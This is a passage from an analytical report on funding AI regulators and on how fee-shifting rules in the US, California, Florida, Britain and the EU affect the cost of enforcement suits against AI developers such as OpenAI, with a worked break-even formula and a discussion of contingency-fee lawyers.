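Companies can also dispute whether they have to pay at all. Amazon and Zalando challenged their places on the Commission's list, lost in the General Court and appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). An AI developer could bring a similar case, arguing that it had not crossed the threshold for computing power or revenue.

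New York's office could reduce this risk by publishing its whole formula as a formal rule, including the measure of size and the source of the figures, before it bills anyone. If the formula appeared only in the bills, a developer might challenge them much as Meta and TikTok did. The rule should also specify what happens to fees already collected if a court rejects the formula. The EU judges chose to protect the Commission's budget, but an American court might order refunds, and a small office that had already spent the money on salaries could struggle to repay it.

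### Depending on the companies that pay

A regulator paid by a handful of companies may become reluctant to upset them. The standard example is the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks and was funded by their fees. Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. In 2011, Senate investigators reported that the office had identified serious problems at the bank for years but done little about them before it failed in 2008. By the time of the report, Congress had already decided to abolish the office.

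Defenders of levies can reply that payers don't control a compulsory charge set by law. A developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can stop inviting METR in, but it must keep paying New York's office to run its models legally in the state. The Office of Thrift Supervision was more exposed to pressure from the banks it charged because they could often choose their regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to it from another federal agency in 2007. A bank that left took its fees with it, so the office had a financial reason to be more lenient than other regulators.

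An AI developer would find it much harder to leave, since it would have to give up business in New York or in the EU. The design of the levy also matters, because a regulator that received a fixed percentage of developers' revenue would lose money whenever it kept a product off the market. The DSA fee is based on the Commission's costs, so if one company loses users, the companies divide the bill differently but the total stays the same. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so the Commission's supervisors don't gain by imposing them either.

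Payers can still influence the regulator when payment is compulsory. They can lobby legislators to cap the levy, or contest each year's bill until the regulator spends much of its time defending its accounts. The danger is greater when there are few payers. The FCA is also funded by fees, but it collects them from tens of thousands of firms. If five AI developers shared a levy equally and two merged, the remaining bills would rise by a quarter, and all four companies would have a stronger reason to demand a cheaper regulator.

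A mix of funding sources would probably work best. A levy on developers could pay for a small permanent team, the regulator could bill a developer directly for an unusually large investigation, and some tax money could keep the team running during a lawsuit over the levy. The team would need at least one or two people who understand the technology, because an office that relies entirely on consultants can't judge the quality of their work.

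## Who pays the costs of a lawsuit

A levy can pay for a regulator's staff, but a lawsuit adds bills for lawyers, experts and document searches on both sides. Under the American rule, each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Fee-shifting rules are exceptions. Under one-way fee-shifting, a developer that loses pays the state's costs, but a state that loses doesn't pay the developer's. Under two-way fee-shifting, whichever side loses pays the other's costs.

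The Congressional Research Service's *Awards of Attorneys’ Fees by Federal Courts and Federal Agencies* counts roughly two hundred federal statutes that depart from the American rule that each side pays its own lawyers. Congress passed them mostly to encourage private lawsuits over matters such as civil rights and pollution. Even without a statute, a federal court can make a losing party that acted in bad faith pay the winner's lawyers.

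### Experts are a separate bill

A rule that shifts lawyers' fees may not shift experts' fees, which could be a large part of the cost of an AI case. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia University Hospitals, Inc. v. Casey* (1991). A hospital won a lawsuit against Pennsylvania over payments under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The trial court awarded it over $100,000 for the fees of an accounting firm and three doctors who specialised in hospital finance, and found their work "essential" to the case. An appeals court cut this to the standard witness fee of $30 a day.

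The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by six votes to three. The statute allowed the winner "a reasonable attorney's fee", and the majority pointed out that at least 34 other federal statutes mentioned experts' fees separately, which would be pointless if lawyers' fees already included them. The ruling covers experts who only advise as well as those who testify. The winner would therefore still pay the full cost of an engineer who spends four months matching a developer's logs but never appears in court.

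The article *Choosing the Insidious Path* argues that *Casey* keeps people out of court if they can't afford experts. Congress changed the result for some discrimination claims later in 1991, but federal courts still require explicit statutory language before they make the losing side pay the winner's expert fees. In 2008, the California Supreme Court similarly held in *Olson v. Automobile Club of Southern California* that a state law on lawyers' fees in public-interest cases did not cover expert witness fees.

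### What California can recover

Under Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 1021.8*, when California's attorney general wins one of a long list of types of case, the court must award "all costs of investigating and prosecuting the action, including expert fees", plus reasonable lawyers' fees. The section does not let a winning defendant recover these costs.

The list includes section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance, which the California Attorney General cites in the complaint against OpenAI. It doesn't include the Unfair Competition Law, the other basis of the suit, or SB 53. The legislature last amended the list in 2023, two years before it passed SB 53, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1021.8*. In the invented case of the missing filter, an attorney general who sued only under SB 53 would have to pay for the engineers even after a complete victory.

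In the OpenAI suit, the state can recover its costs on the nuisance claim, which probably needs the most expert evidence but is harder to win than the deception claim. If the judge accepts only the deception claim, the state will probably have to pay its own experts. If the state wins both, OpenAI could argue that it owes only the costs of the nuisance claim. The words "the action" favour the state, and one investigation served both claims, which also helps it, but a court would have to settle the point.

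The award of fees and costs could exceed the penalties, which might total only $400,000 if the court counted incidents instead of misled customers. In a case about a mismanaged charitable trust, the attorney general recovered $1,654,083.65 in fees and costs, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Special Fee Shifting Statute*. The provision used in that case also makes the award mandatory, and the court didn't have to weigh the award against the money the state had won.

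If the state loses, it might owe OpenAI some ordinary court costs, such as transcripts, but section 1021.8 doesn't make it pay for OpenAI's lawyers or experts. By contrast, California's *Civil Code section 3496* (Public.Law) lets a court award investigation costs and lawyers' fees to whichever side wins certain nuisance cases about obscenity, illegal gambling or prostitution.

These rules give a state lawyer a reason to add a nuisance claim to an AI case that doesn't need one. This could backfire, because a weak claim gives the developer something extra to attack, and the state recovers nothing under section 1021.8 if the claim fails.

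### When Florida would have to pay

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) seeks lawyers' fees, the state's investigation costs and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

If the court imposes civil penalties, the state can claim reasonable lawyers' fees and costs, according to the Florida Senate's text of the penalty section. The act doesn't give OpenAI a matching right. Under another section, in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), the winner of a private suit may recover its fees from the loser. When the state starts the case, however, the court may award fees only if the losing side raised no genuine issue of law or fact or acted in bad faith.

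Florida would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees only if it had sued without any real case or for an improper reason, not merely because a judge preferred OpenAI's experts. If Florida wins an injunction but no penalties, the same test limits its ability to recover its own fees from OpenAI, which will almost certainly raise at least one genuine issue.

Neither section mentions experts. Florida courts can generally treat a testifying expert's fee as a cost, but the fee of a specialist who only searched the logs may be harder to include. Florida's other claims, such as negligence, fall outside the act, so its fee rules wouldn't apply to a win on those claims alone.

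### When a federal agency loses

The Equal Access to Justice Act makes the federal government pay the legal costs of some opponents who defeat it. It would apply if the FTC sued an AI company and lost, but it doesn't bind the states. According to *Equal Access to Justice Act*, an overview by ACUS, the federal agency that studies government procedure, a business can claim only if its net worth is no more than $7 million and it has no more than 500 employees. An individual can claim only with a net worth of up to $2 million.

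A winner within those limits gets its costs unless the government shows that its position was "substantially justified" or that special circumstances would make an award unjust. A position is substantially justified if it had a reasonable basis in law and fact. This test covers the agency's conduct before the lawsuit as well as its arguments in court. An agency with no technologists could fail it by suing over a test result that nobody had checked. The award can include expert witnesses and necessary studies or tests, but it normally pays lawyers at most $125 an hour, far below what a large firm charges.

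A small company can sometimes recover legal costs even if it loses. In one labour case, the government asked for $126,000 in penalties but could impose only $7,000, and a court awarded the company part of its costs because the demand had been excessive. An agency risks a similar award if it multiplies a penalty by the number of customers a small AI company has.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far too big for the main provision, but there are two possible ways around its size limits. First, tax-exempt organisations with no more than 500 employees qualify whatever their net worth, so the OpenAI Foundation might try to claim its legal costs if a federal agency sued it. The government would probably answer that the for-profit company had paid the legal bills. Second, one appeals court has accepted that a small subsidiary can qualify even if its parent is too large.

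The bad-faith exception applies to parties of any size. The act lets courts order the federal government to pay the other side's legal fees wherever the common law would let them order any other losing party to do so. A large developer could therefore recover its fees if it proved that an agency had sued in bad faith, but not if the agency had brought a reasonable case and lost.

### Britain and the EU

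British courts normally make the loser pay the winner's legal costs. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, fined Pfizer and Flynn over the supply of epilepsy drugs. The companies appealed to a specialist tribunal, which largely ruled in their favour and ordered the regulator to pay part of their costs. The Court of Appeal reversed that order because it thought public bodies should usually be exempt when they lose a case brought in the public interest.

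In May 2022 the Supreme Court restored the tribunal's order. Clifford Chance's *CMA suffers major blow in Supreme Court costs case* (2022) says the court held that public bodies have no general protection from costs orders, but that a court must consider whether routine orders would have a "chilling effect" on them. Bristows' *UK Supreme Court settles starting point for costs awards against public bodies* quotes the judges' refusal to assume such an effect "in every situation and for every public body". New Law Journal's *Regulator is exception to the rule* (2022) reports that the regulator of solicitors kept its protection. A British regulator enforcing AI rules couldn't be sure of similar treatment, and would need evidence that costs orders would deter it.

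The EU courts also order the loser to pay the winner's costs if the winner asks. The winner can claim lawyers' fees and other expenses that were necessary for the court case, but not the cost of the investigation before it. A developer that overturned a fine would therefore still bear the cost of answering the European Commission's questions, and the Commission couldn't recover what it had spent on testing the model if it won. Since the Commission's own staff lawyers do most of its court work, it usually has less to claim than the company. A costs order is also less of a risk for the Commission than for a small state office, because the amount is small compared with a fine that could reach hundreds of millions of euros.

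### How many violations pay for a case

A simple formula shows how much these rules matter to an enforcer deciding whether to sue:

E = p(nF + aC) − C − (1 − p)bD

E is the enforcer's expected financial result, meaning the average if it could bring the same case many times. The other letters are:

- p, the chance of winning
- n, the number of violations it proves if it wins
- F, the penalty for each violation
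- a, the share of its own costs it recovers if it wins
- C, its own costs
- b, the share of the developer's costs it owes if it loses
- D, the developer's costs

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an attorney general has a 60% chance of winning a case that costs the state $3 million and the developer $10 million, and that the penalty is $1 million per violation. If each side pays its own costs (no fee-shifting), each violation adds $600,000 to the expected penalties, so the state needs five violations to cover its costs.

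With full one-way shifting, the state also has a 60% chance of getting its $3 million back, which is worth $1.8 million. That leaves $1.2 million, which two violations would cover. With full two-way shifting, the state also has a 40% chance of owing $10 million, which adds $4 million to its expected costs. It then needs 8.7 violations, or nine in practice.

The table gives the number of violations needed to break even at three different chances of winning.

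| Fee rule | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shifting | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Full one-way shifting | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Full two-way shifting | 31 | 9 | 2 |

Two-way shifting hurts uncertain cases most, and the first lawsuits over AI safety evidence are likely to be uncertain because no court has ruled on such evidence. With these costs, the state would prefer two-way shifting to no shifting only if its chance of winning were above 77%. The threshold would be 50% if both sides spent the same amount, but the developer spends much more.

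The result also depends on whether expert fees are recoverable. If $1.2 million of the state's $3 million went to experts and a one-way rule covered only the other $1.8 million, the state would need four violations rather than two to break even.

A court might count the missing filter as only one violation. With a 60% chance of winning, the state would then expect to lose $2.4 million if each side paid its own costs, and $600,000 if the defendant also had to repay all the state's costs whenever the state won. At the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 per violation, the state would need 2,000 violations to break even if each side paid its own costs.

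### What the formula leaves out

Enforcers also sue for injunctions, which bring in no penalties. Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on 28 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). California's attorney general may think that an order to contain test agents properly is worth several million dollars of public money. A negative E is the amount the state expects to pay for that order, and the case may still be worth bringing.

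The formula also treats penalties as the enforcer's income, but enforcers often don't keep them. In Florida, civil penalties go to the state's general revenue, while recovered lawyers' fees and investigation costs go to a trust fund for legal work, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 501.2101*. In the example, an office under such a rule would expect to lose $3 million without shifting and $1.2 million with full one-way shifting, however many violations it proved. Cost recovery can therefore matter more to the lawyers choosing cases than a higher maximum penalty would.

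California's rules are more favorable to its enforcers. Costs recovered under section 1021.8 go to a special fund for public-rights enforcement, and a 2004 ballot measure reserved penalties under the Unfair Competition Law for consumer-protection work. Wherever the recovered money goes, the state has to pay its experts during the case and may wait years for an award while the developer appeals.

Who pays the costs can also affect the chance of winning. If the state expects to recover its costs, it may hire a second expert and improve its chances, and the developer may respond by spending more.

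### Settlement

Fee rules also affect cases that never reach trial, because each side compares a settlement offer with what it expects a trial to cost. In the same example with five violations, suppose both sides agree that the state has a 60% chance of winning. Without fee shifting, the state would expect to break even at trial, so any settlement payment would leave it better off. The developer would expect to lose $3 million in penalties and spend $10 million on its defence, so it would pay up to $13 million to avoid a trial.

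With one-way shifting, the state wouldn't settle for less than $1.8 million, and the developer would pay up to $14.8 million. With two-way shifting, the state expects to lose $2.2 million at trial, so it would rather drop the case for nothing than go to trial, and the most the developer would pay falls to $10.8 million. The actual settlement would depend on who bargains better, but a state that doesn't risk paying the developer's costs starts from a stronger position.

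Two-way shifting can also make settlement less likely if both sides are too optimistic about winning, because they then disagree about who will pay $13 million in costs as well as about the penalties.

In many California civil cases, a party that rejects a settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay for the other side's experts. The California Legislature's *AB 732* (2001) exempted enforcement suits that the attorney general or local prosecutors bring in the name of the people from this rule. So in such a suit, neither OpenAI nor the state can use the threat of its expert bills to push the other into accepting an early offer.

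A state that settles also has to negotiate its costs. Section 1021.8 applies when the attorney general "prevails", so a developer could argue that a settlement without a finding of fault doesn't qualify. The safest course is to write the investigation and expert costs into the agreement as a separate sum.

### Evidence on fee rules

Little direct evidence shows how fee rules affect public enforcers, and apparently none concerns AI. The best-known natural experiment concerns private claims. Florida made losers pay in medical malpractice cases between 1980 and 1985, and the economists James Hughes and Edward Snyder compared claims under that rule with claims under the American rule. Under the loser-pays rule, patients dropped more claims. Those who continued won more often and received more money, which suggests the rule had discouraged weaker claims. The defence also spent more on the cases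 that went to court.

An attorney general may react differently from an injured patient, since losing a case won't bankrupt the state. But the study gives some support to the formula's prediction that two-way shifting discourages uncertain cases. Some of those cases would have no merit, and a developer that has done nothing wrong can fairly complain if it must spend $10 million to prove that. Others would have merit but incomplete evidence, and an enforcer without technical staff will have such cases more often than most enforcers.

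### Outside lawyers who pay for the experts

A state can avoid most of the financial risk by hiring a private law firm on contingency, which means the firm gets a share of the money if the state wins and no fee if it loses. Florida has hired Keller Postman for its OpenAI suit, according to the firm's announcement, *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The announcement doesn't establish that the firm is working on contingency. Florida's attorney general has said that many of the state's outside firms work on contingency or at reduced rates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boies Schiller, Cooper & Kirk Team Up With Republican Florida AG*.

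In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter dated 29 April, the Iowa Attorney General's office asks for permission to hire the firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency basis to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office argues that the claims are new and complex and that a lawsuit would need extensive resources, including experts.

The Florida Attorney General's *Contingency Fee Agreement for Private Attorney Services*, signed in April 2025 for the state's case against the social media company Snap, for example, requires the law firm to hire the experts and pay them as the case goes along. The state keeps final control of the case and must approve the choice of experts. This solves the problem of paying for experts, but an office without technologists still has to judge whether they are good.

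In 2010 the California Supreme Court allowed local governments to use contingency-fee lawyers in a public nuisance case over lead paint, provided that government lawyers kept control of the litigation. The cover of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI lists only state lawyers.

Small states have the most to gain from contingency fees. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told Bloomberg Law that his consumer team has six or seven lawyers on any given day (*States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*, 2025). He said small states use contingency fees because they don't want to risk taxpayers' money.

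Bloomberg Law reported that Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million in fees, or about 27%, from a proposed $1.38 billion settlement between Texas and Google. Florida's limits are much tighter. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* limit a firm's contingency fee to 25% of the first $10 million, and the percentage falls in steps to 5% of anything above $25 million. Total fees can't exceed $50 million, excluding expenses. The attorney general must also explain in writing why the arrangement is cost-effective and in the public interest, and publish the contract.

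Critics worry that private firms choose the cases. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland, told Bloomberg Law that firms "always shop cases" to attorneys general. Lawyers who represent technology companies complained that these firms seek large payments instead of changes in conduct, and the Texas settlement didn't require Google to change its business practices. These lawyers have clients to protect, but the Snap contract partly supports their complaint. It excludes the value of any injunction from the recovery, so the firm earns nothing extra for winning an injunction that makes Snap safer.

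A contingency firm also needs a much bigger case than the state does. In the earlier example, with a 60% chance of winning and $3 million in costs, a firm that wasn't separately repaid for its expenses would need a $5 million fee from a win to break even. Under Florida's fee scale, earning that much takes a recovery of $30 million, or 30 violations at $1 million each. The state would break even at five violations if it paid for the case itself. A firm might accept those odds against a company with millions of misled customers, but it would have little reason to take a case about one filter that was off for 19 days.
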